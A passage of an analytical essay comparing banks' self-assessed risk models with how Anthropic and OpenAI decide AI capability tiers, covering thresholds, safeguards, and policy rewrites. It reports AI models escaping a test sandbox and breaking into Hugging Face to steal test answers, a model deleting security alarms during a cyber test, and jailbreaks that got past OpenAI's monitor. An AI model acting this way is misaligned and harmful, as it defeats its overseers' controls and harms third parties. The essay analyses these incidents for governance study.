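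The European Central Bank carried out a large review of banks' models between 2016 and 2021. It reported that the review had raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (their loans and other assets multiplied by risk weights) by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it examined. That suggests many models had been too lenient, though a supervisor can also demand extra caution simply because a bank lacks data.

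In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed an "output floor", which limits how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. For a bank with €100 billion of loans to companies without credit ratings, the standardised approach gives risk-weighted assets of €100 billion. If the bank's own models give €60 billion, the floor raises this to €72.5 billion, and the required capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Once the floor applies, understating risk further does not reduce the bank's required capital.

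The floor has two weaknesses. A bank whose models give €80 billion can still gain by understating its risks until the figure falls to €72.5 billion. And a bank whose borrowers are very safe has to hold capital as though they were riskier. This restores some of the incentive to prefer risky loans, which the models were meant to remove.

Governments have not applied the floor consistently. The European Union began to phase it in during 2025, with temporary relief for some loans. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) calculated that the full version would add about €500 billion to EU banks' risk-weighted assets by 2033, an average increase of 8%. The United States then rejected the floor. In May, *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) said this left the EU with difficult decisions.

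By October the French supervisor wanted permanent changes to the European floor, but supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resisted (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that, of the options under discussion, making the temporary relief permanent would reduce the burden on banks most by 2033. On 1 December, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reported the French argument that the European Central Bank's review and later repairs to the models had already dealt with the unexplained differences between banks. If so, the floor may now mostly penalise banks with safe borrowers. But the full floor has never been in force, so nobody can yet compare how honestly banks estimate risk with and without it.

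### AI developers as their own assessors

Like banks, AI developers are worse off when they report more risk, and they have at least as much discretion over what goes into the assessment. A developer chooses how long its testers spend looking for prompts and tools that bring out a model's abilities, and how much weight to give an expert's worries. It would keep this discretion even if outsiders approved the testing method. German banks understated risk even when they used approved risk models, mainly on new loans, and an AI developer's decisions nearly always concern a new AI model.

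Banks understated risk more when they were short of capital, which suggests looking for late tier increases at AI companies that are short of money or losing ground to a rival. A developer's careful decisions when it faces neither pressure are therefore limited evidence of what it would do under them.

The incentives differ in two ways. First, a bank saves a little capital with every small reduction in its risk estimate, while an AI developer gains only by keeping a model below a threshold. The developer therefore has a strong reason to understate a model's abilities when the model is close to the threshold, and no reason when it is far below. Second, a bank in the yellow zone is penalized because its reported risk turned out to be too low, whereas a developer's policy adds burdens when the developer reports that the risk is high. Being near a threshold therefore gives a bank a reason to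 be more cautious but gives a developer a reason to be less cautious.

The largest difference between banks and AI developers is that outsiders can check a bank's estimates against later outcomes. The international disclosure rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, include a form on which banks compare their estimates with actual defaults. A large bank has thousands of borrowers, some of whom default every year, and its trading desk produces a new result every day. Even with thousands of loans, supervisors struggled to prove that one bank's model was biased. An AI developer makes only a handful of determinations a year and has no outcome comparable to a loan default to check them against.

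An AI developer's estimate is also hard to compare with a rival's. Several banks often lend to the same company, but normally only one developer can test an unreleased model in depth, and developers define their thresholds differently. This matters because banks seem to have been more honest where a second opinion existed. Plosser and Santos found less understatement of risk for listed companies, and Behn and colleagues found less for the few German borrowers that had a public credit rating.

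## The public record: when AI developers have raised their models' tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI made most of the tier increases they have announced since 2025 as a precaution, before they had firm evidence that the model was dangerous. Most increases also came on the day the company released a new model, with the safeguards for the higher tier already working. The precaution suggests that developers act early, although they also seem to time increases for when a higher tier would place little extra burden on them.

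The table lists the main tier increases at the two companies, along with some notable rule-outs and two alerts at Google. It leaves out Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which needs a section of its own.

| Date | Model and danger | First public warning sign | Determination | Precautionary? | Safeguards ready that day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, weapons | Anthropic's own warning about its next models | Below the threshold | Rule-out | Not required |
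| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, weapons | February 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards applied | Yes | Yes |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | February 2025 | High | Yes | Yes |
| During 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (cyberattacks) and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (weapons) | The alerts themselves | Alert threshold reached | Alert only | Not required |
| November and December 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, cyberattacks | Sharp rise in hacking test scores | Below High | Rule-out | Not required |
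| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyberattacks | November 2025 | High | Yes | Mostly; one set disputed |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, cyberattacks | High rating since February | Below Critical | Rule-out | Critical safeguards not required |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, cyberattacks | Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Critical not ruled out | Yes | No |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra, cyberattacks | As above | Critical | No | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |
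| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, AI self-improvement | Research milestone, September 2026 | High | No | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |

Google's alerts warn that a tier increase may follow, but they are not increases. The five increases on the public record come from only two companies, and OpenAI made four of them, if Astra's two dates count as one increase.

### Anthropic's weapons safeguards

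Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which make it harder to steal the model or use it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the time, Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold for those safeguards. Its policy required them unless Anthropic had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold, so a model with unclear test results went into the higher tier.

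Three months before it activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had ruled out the need for them on Claude Sonnet 3.7 but warned that its next models might well need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare the safeguards in anticipation of those models. Acting before it was sure they were needed also let the company test and refine them in advance.

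The preparation kept the cost of the higher tier fairly low. The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller AI programs that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's early tests suggested that they needed only a moderate amount of extra computing power. They target extended help with making a weapon and ignore single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, so most customers would rarely notice them. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model, which gives staff more time to catch a thief. All this took a lot of engineering work, but Anthropic could still sell the model from the first day.

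Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, it still had not resolved this question for its models in general. When it introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic sponsored had ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more capable models are available by the time they finish.

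Anthropic's decision to raise Opus 4's tier is good evidence that it was willing to act without proof that the model was dangerous. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted early, because the tests had not shown that the model was safe either.

### OpenAI's biology designation

OpenAI first used its High tier for biology two months later, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The tier covers models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but chose "a precautionary approach", according to a copy of its announcement kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents.

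OpenAI first warned of this in February 2025, when it released a research tool called deep research and reported that several biology tests indicated its models were on the cusp of this ability. In April it released another strong model, o3, and again kept it below High. OpenAI later said that in June it had announced that its models were approaching the threshold and had described the safeguards it was preparing. It raised the tier in July, when the safeguards were ready.

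OpenAI's warnings gave outsiders several months' notice, but its use of "on the cusp" in February leaves unclear whether the July increase was prompt. The phrase could mean that OpenAI expected its next model to cross the threshold and planned accordingly, or that the current one might already have crossed it.

Seven months after the increase, the biology test results were still inconclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, includes a test in which models must find errors in published laboratory procedures. Every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On a test about problems in virology experiments, every model beat the median expert score of 22%. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals to answer as successes so that they don't make the model appear less capable than it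 is.

For at least a year, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" its leading models as High in biology. By November 2026, it wrote that GPT-6.2 "meets" the High threshold. A developer can evidently keep a precautionary designation for a long time, but the delay in reaching a firm finding mattered little here because the High safeguards applied either way.

### OpenAI's cyber designation

OpenAI took longer to raise its models' tier for cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player breaks into a prepared computer system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's set in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. OpenAI still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, as it did the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex, in December. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it placed in the High tier for cyberattacks.

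OpenAI explained that capture-the-flag was only one of three tests a model had to pass. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently enough to do so at scale or without being noticed. Capture-the-flag tests the first skill. OpenAI tests whole attacks on a simulated network called the Cyber Range, and tests consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High, though it was not certain of this.

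| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI said it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked consistency. But the two models' scores on the consistency test differ by only three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 of the test's challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI's leaders also considered other evidence, but if this test was decisive, the December decision to rule out High was very close.

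The Cyber Range results better justify the change of tier. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running altered software, find a copy, work out how it functioned and break in. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers told them which parts of the computer's memory to attack, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without this help. In another scenario, it set off too many alarms to finish, so it searched the system, found a key in a log and deleted the alarms, which OpenAI had not intended to be possible.

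Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, were less conclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges and 72% of its challenges on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had released in December and rated below High, solved 100% and 80%. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a harder set that tested attacks with many stages. These results could mean that OpenAI was cautious when it raised the tier in February or that it was already late.

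OpenAI made a rule-out easier to reach by requiring a model to pass all three tests, since failing any one is enough. Its reasoning makes sense if each test accurately shows whether a model has the skill. But OpenAI treats test results as only a lower bound on a model's ability, most recently in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), so failing one of the three is fairly weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

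### Were the cyber safeguards ready?

OpenAI had spent months on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It trained the model to refuse requests for harmful attacks, built a system to monitor users' conversations, and required people who often did risky security work to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) noted that paying customers could use the model immediately, but that OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model on a large scale.

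The monitoring still had gaps. In 1,375 hours, testers hired to attack it found six "universal jailbreaks", which are methods of getting past a safeguard that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Other testers found 132 cases in which the monitor should have blocked something but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that these gaps were not serious enough to stop the release, because it had other safeguards and would fix problems as they appeared. "Ready" in the table therefore means that the developer thought its safeguards were good enough.

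OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against a model rated High for cybersecurity misbehaving while the company's own staff use it, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, breaking commitments that a new California law had made binding. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

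OpenAI said it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the protection only for models that combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led public rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

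OpenAI's system card makes the defence harder to accept. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also reported that a US government testing centre saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks for tens of hours. When monitoring internal use, OpenAI checked the model's actions only afterwards, which it acknowledged would be inadequate if the requirement applied. The two sides mostly agreed about which protections existed but disagreed about whether the tier required them. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

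The dispute shows that a company can also reduce the burden of a tier increase by announcing the higher tier on time and then interpreting that tier's obligations narrowly. A study that recorded only the date of the increase would classify the increase as prompt.

### Critical, the expensive tier

Raising a model from High to Critical disrupts OpenAI's work much more than raising it to High, because it can halt development. This makes it the best test of whether the prospect of disruption leads a developer to delay raising a tier.

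By July 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol and had ruled out Critical cyber ability in the model. In OpenAI's tests, the model could discover flaws and build parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole attack on its own. That month, Sol and a stronger unreleased model used a previously unknown flaw to escape a closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

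Several critics thought the models had met OpenAI's definition of Critical. When Nolan asked OpenAI about this for a Fortune article in July 2026, the company replied only that it was reviewing the incident. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but acknowledged some room for doubt. One of the two definitions requires a model to find and exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. The other definition, a new kind of attack carried out from a broad goal, doesn't depend on this wording.

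On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that its previous models, including Sol, were High and not Critical. It also said in that announcement that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a newer model that was not involved in the break-in. This is the only tier increase in the table that came before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

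OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release by several weeks when it raised the tier. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the tier, because a company whose models had just broken into another firm would probably have stopped some training to improve its security anyway.

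OpenAI made its firm finding on 1 September, when it also announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the model went on sale. OpenAI therefore took the cautious step when it was expensive, but confirmed the finding only when it could also announce adequate safeguards. The evidence had also improved in the meantime, as Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system in tests run by experts, and had turned them into working attacks.

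### AI self-improvement

OpenAI raised the tier in its third field, self-improvement, about eight months after confidently ruling out an increase. A model is High in this field if it is as good as a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, partly because the model did slightly worse than its predecessor at diagnosing 20 real problems that had each delayed OpenAI's work by at least a day. In March it wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no plausible chance of being High.

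By September, AI agents were taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across OpenAI's research teams, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and placed it at High for self-improvement, where it remains. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol is still below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

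In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it was "deploying externally". This leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had reached this level earlier. Internal use matters most for this danger, because a model can speed up AI research without going on sale. Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies' safety reports, gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra was High, but doubted that its safeguards would be enough if they were seriously needed.

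### Tiers that stay raised

OpenAI's tier increases have lasted. Its leading models have stayed at High in biology since July 2025 and have risen from High to Critical in cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Sol's lower tier for self-improvement does not reverse an earlier increase, because Sol is a different, less capable model. To remove Opus 4's safeguards, Anthropic would have needed to show that the model was below the threshold, and its test results were too ambiguous to show that.

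A developer that acts on slight suspicions should sometimes turn out to be wrong, so a lack of reversals might suggest that these companies wait for fairly strong evidence. But they also release stronger models every few months. By the time anyone could show that the first model was harmless, its successor might well be over the threshold, and the developer would gain little from revisiting the first model's tier.

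### Acting early or waiting until it is cheap

A precautionary designation comes earlier than one that waits for proof, but it may still be late. In the worked example of a developer with a conflict of interest, society wanted the tier raised once the chance that the model was over the threshold passed 2%, while the developer waited for 50%. A company could truthfully write "we cannot rule it out" at either figure, or anywhere in between. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish a probability with these designations, so outsiders cannot tell how high a probability it took for them to act.

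There is also an innocent explanation for why safeguards are usually ready on the day a tier is raised. Both companies usually announce a model's tier when they release it, and their policies require the safeguards to be ready by then. If the safeguards were late, an honest company would delay the release, and outsiders would see a late product but not a late tier increase. A company tempted to stall would be more likely to rule out the danger and release the model without the extra safeguards, so rule-outs shortly before an increase deserve the closest attention.

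The most interesting case is GPT-5.2-Codex, for which OpenAI ruled out a High designation, apparently by a small margin on at least one test. OpenAI's hired testers were still attacking the new cyber monitor in December and January, so a High designation in December would probably have meant delaying the release or restricting the model. OpenAI raised the tier for the next model once the monitor was ready. These decisions are consistent with stalling, but also with OpenAI honestly thinking that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short and preparing for its successor. The improvement on the Cyber Range gives some support to the second explanation.

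Five increases are too few to separate the two kinds of developer statistically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer that plans well has its safeguards ready on the day of 80% of its increases, and one that stalls has them ready for 95%. If Astra's increase dates from 7 August, safeguards were ready for four of the five. The chance of exactly that result is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41% for the planner, and 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 20% for the staller,

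so the record favours good planning by two to one. If Astra's increase dates from the firm finding on 1 September, safeguards were ready for all five. The chances become 0.8⁵ = 33% and 0.95⁵ = 77%, and the record favours stalling by more than two to one. The conclusion depends on which of two dates to use for one model. Even these odds overstate the evidence, because four of the five decisions come from the same company and are not independent.

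More cases would be of limited help, because nobody knows when any of these models crossed its threshold, or in some cases whether it did. Altman and Rijken had a separate measure of each company's health, so they could say that S&P downgraded companies about half a year late. In AI, the time from the first public warning to the tier increase ranged from under three weeks for Astra's precautionary designation to about five months for biology. These intervals don't measure delay, because a developer that warns the public early will have a long interval even if it acts promptly, and there is no interval at all if the developer gives no warning. The record therefore cannot show whether tier increases are late, how late they are on average, or whether Anthropic is quicker than OpenAI.

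The record also contains almost no cases of a developer raising the tier of a model it had already rated, the equivalent of a credit agency downgrading a borrower. Every increase in the table came with a new model. The closest case was GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped break into Hugging Face after OpenAI had rated and released it, but OpenAI left its tier at High.

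## Changed thresholds and dropped consequences: policy texts and insider testimony

A developer can also avoid a tier increase by changing its own policy, either rewriting a threshold so that its models no longer cross it or removing the obligations that made crossing it burdensome. Neither change would appear in a list of tier increases. Anthropic has made both kinds since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who led the largest rewrite, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) how the old rules pressured the company to find its models below the thresholds. His account is the most direct evidence so far that the burden of a higher tier affects the people who decide whether to assign it.

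### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log that gives reasons for most of the changes. The table lists the changes that matter most for tier decisions. Its last column is an inference from the wording.

| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | These abilities, at the level first set, don't need ASL-3 safeguards | Fewer tier increases |
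| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic must show that a model is well below a threshold | Preset tests may miss new dangers or be too strict | Earlier tier increases |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the danger at this level | A cheaper tier |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Lower AI research threshold removed | Part of a general rewrite | Later tier increases |
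| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped | One company's restraint achieves little if others carry on | A much cheaper tier |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" means the pace of progress, not researchers' output | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Later tier increases |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must also be twice as fast as in the past | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration | Later tier increases |

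The autonomy threshold in the 2023 policy concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. A model that reached it would have automatically needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that required it only to test the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic said the original threshold was a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were.

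That is a reasonable thing to learn in a year. But Anthropic also disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the old policy before updating the policy, though the old policy arguably required the update first. It thought the new tests were better. It had also finished one round of testing three days late. Version 2.0 extended the testing deadline from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush, but a longer gap between tests also gives a model more time to pass a threshold unnoticed.

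Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, and this rule led it to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. Overall, the version made one kind of tier increase less likely and another kind more likely, which is hard to explain as a plan to avoid increases.

The changes to the AI research threshold are more one-sided. From March 2025 it had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level, but admitted that ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible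 Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level. A model reached the remaining threshold if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic added that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

This is the clearest case of a threshold disappearing as models approached it, but the change saved Anthropic little work. Crossing the lower level would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful aims of their own. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the determination. The change mainly spared Anthropic from having to announce that its models could replace junior researchers.

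In version 3.1, Anthropic defined "doubling the rate of progress" as doubling the improvement in AI itself rather than researchers' productivity, which made the threshold harder to reach, and called the change a clarification. In version 3.4, it addressed the case where AI's help only offsets a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI improved by 10 units a year in its best years before AI helped with research. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so progress would now be 5 units a year without AI's help, but with that help it is still 10. Anthropic decided that this doubling would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect acceleration. Progress would have to reach 20 units a year.

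Each of these decisions is defensible, but all three made the research threshold harder to cross. If each clarification were equally likely to make it harder or easier, all three would make it harder one time in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence of a motive. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, making it easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. The earlier version required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and the new one requires only comparable damage. But the model must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, while before it only had to give significant help to a team with expert backing.

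Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that Anthropic's August Risk Report covers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models at that date had plausibly crossed the threshold anyway.

### Lighter consequences

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 removed the commitment and turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

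Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it develops a model over the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it must match their safeguards or delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

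The May 2025 change drew less attention but followed a similar pattern. Eight days before it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security part of that standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to cover. Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that a would-be weapon maker was more likely to trick the model into helping than to obtain a stolen copy. Karnofsky says that stopping technically skilled staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both may be true, but a developer that announces a tier increase on time, with its safeguards ready, may have managed this partly by lowering the requirements for those safeguards.

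### "An enormous amount of pressure"

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its own policy. He had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. His argument starts from the old policy's two most demanding thresholds, one for weapons and the upper one for AI research. Anthropic had not specified their safeguards in detail, but its staff understood that the safeguards would have to protect the models from theft by state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years.

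Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that much security in two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. He also thought a pause would achieve little, because some rivals were not far behind and would treat it as an opportunity.

A pause also might not alarm governments, because the evidence would probably be ambiguous. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high. Anthropic was already in this position on biological weapons. Karnofsky expected that a company that stopped work because of such evidence would appear to be raising a false alarm.

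Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company" with little benefit to the public. As a result, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", but he wished the pressure were not there.

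Karnofsky concluded that lighter consequences would make honesty easier. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to argue that it met a standard. In a Risk Report, it only has to describe the risk, whatever its level. To keep up the pressure for better safeguards, it now publishes goals that are ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster by chasing a personal best than a world record. His main evidence is the ASL-3 work. Making models hard to trick into helping with weapons needed cooperation from many busy teams, and he believes Anthropic would not have managed it without a written goal, which was demanding but within reach.

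This testimony is strong evidence about the incentive, because Karnofsky took part in the work and the admission is awkward for his employer. He did have some reason to emphasise the pressure under the old policy, since he was arguing for the rewrite and greater pressure strengthened his case. His denial that the pressure changed any decision is weaker evidence. In the worked example of a developer with a conflict of interest, staff who gave each new result half its proper weight doubled the delay without any bad faith, and they too would have denied making unreasonable calls.

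The mechanism he describes also matches Herpfer and Maturana's finding that agencies downgraded companies later when the downgrade would cost the company more.

### Would a cheaper tier be a more honest one?

The worked example can be adapted to test Karnofsky's conclusion. The developer still bears 100 of the harm if its model is over the threshold, and all the other numbers are again invented. Suppose full safeguards prevent all the harm but cost the developer 90, including delay and lost revenue. It raises the tier only when the probability that the model is over the threshold passes 90%. Lighter safeguards prevent 30% of the harm and cost 10, so the developer gains from them when

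30 × *p* > 10

which means when *p* is above 33%. If evidence arrives at the same pace as before, it acts 5.8 months sooner.

Acting sooner has to make up for doing less. If the expected harm is spread evenly over time, the full safeguards have prevented more of it *t* months after the lighter ones would have begun, once

*t* − 5.8 > 0.3 × *t*

which is after about 8.3 months. The lighter rule is therefore better over a short period, or if the evidence never becomes strong enough to push the probability to 90%. Karnofsky expects companies to stay in the grey zone for a long time. If he is right, a developer like this one would never apply the heavy rule, and modest safeguards would be better than none.

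The obvious objection to Karnofsky's argument is that a tier with few consequences is easy to declare because it means little. Anthropic declared the research threshold met on 10 November 2026, less than nine months after it dropped the pause commitment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. Both the argument and the objection predict this kind of candour. The threshold requires Anthropic to run ambitious security research projects, among other things, and it had already launched those projects by April.

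Anthropic's next actions suggest that it took the finding seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that developers needed to slow down. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reported a delay in training. A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but it can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have no written condition to hold it to.

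OpenAI's experience is some evidence against Karnofsky's argument. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, despite the prospect of a halt, although silence would have been hard to defend so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it would revise the policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If the revision makes the Critical tier less disruptive, OpenAI, like Anthropic, will have weakened a consequence soon after it began to matter.

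The timing of Anthropic's rewrite supports a harsher view, that the company gave up its commitments as they began to constrain it. It removed the lower research threshold two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it, and dropped the pause commitment when its leaders thought the most demanding thresholds might be two years away. Karnofsky denies that high risk from current models prompted the change. He says he wanted it sooner, because the old rules were distorting the company's assessments every day. Asked why Anthropic had not waited until the last possible moment, he replied that this moment might come relatively soon, and that changing the policy then would send a worse signal to other companies. In explaining the timing, he also concedes that the commitment was close to having an effect.

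Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, disliked the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they warn that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks such a commitment attracts scrutiny, and if it does pause, its warning is believable because pausing is costly. They doubt that people would be as alarmed if Anthropic admitted to high risk in a Risk Report while defending the release. They also note that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the commitment seem more binding than it was.

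But Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind or used an exception for dangerous competitors, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. They preferred that it admit the limits of what it would do and publish more about its models, including those it uses only internally. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested modest commitments it could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it releases very capable models.

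### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

The exception that Williams and Freund mention was narrow at first. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk.

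*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such clauses in at least six of the thirteen safety policies published by October 2025. These clauses concern marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists.

| Company | What a rival's model can change | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until February 2026) | The safeguards required | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
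| OpenAI | The safeguards required | OpenAI must confirm the facts, admit the change and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Security against theft | Public models with weaker security must have similar abilities |
| Meta | Whether a model reaches the critical threshold | The threat must depend on "this particular model" |
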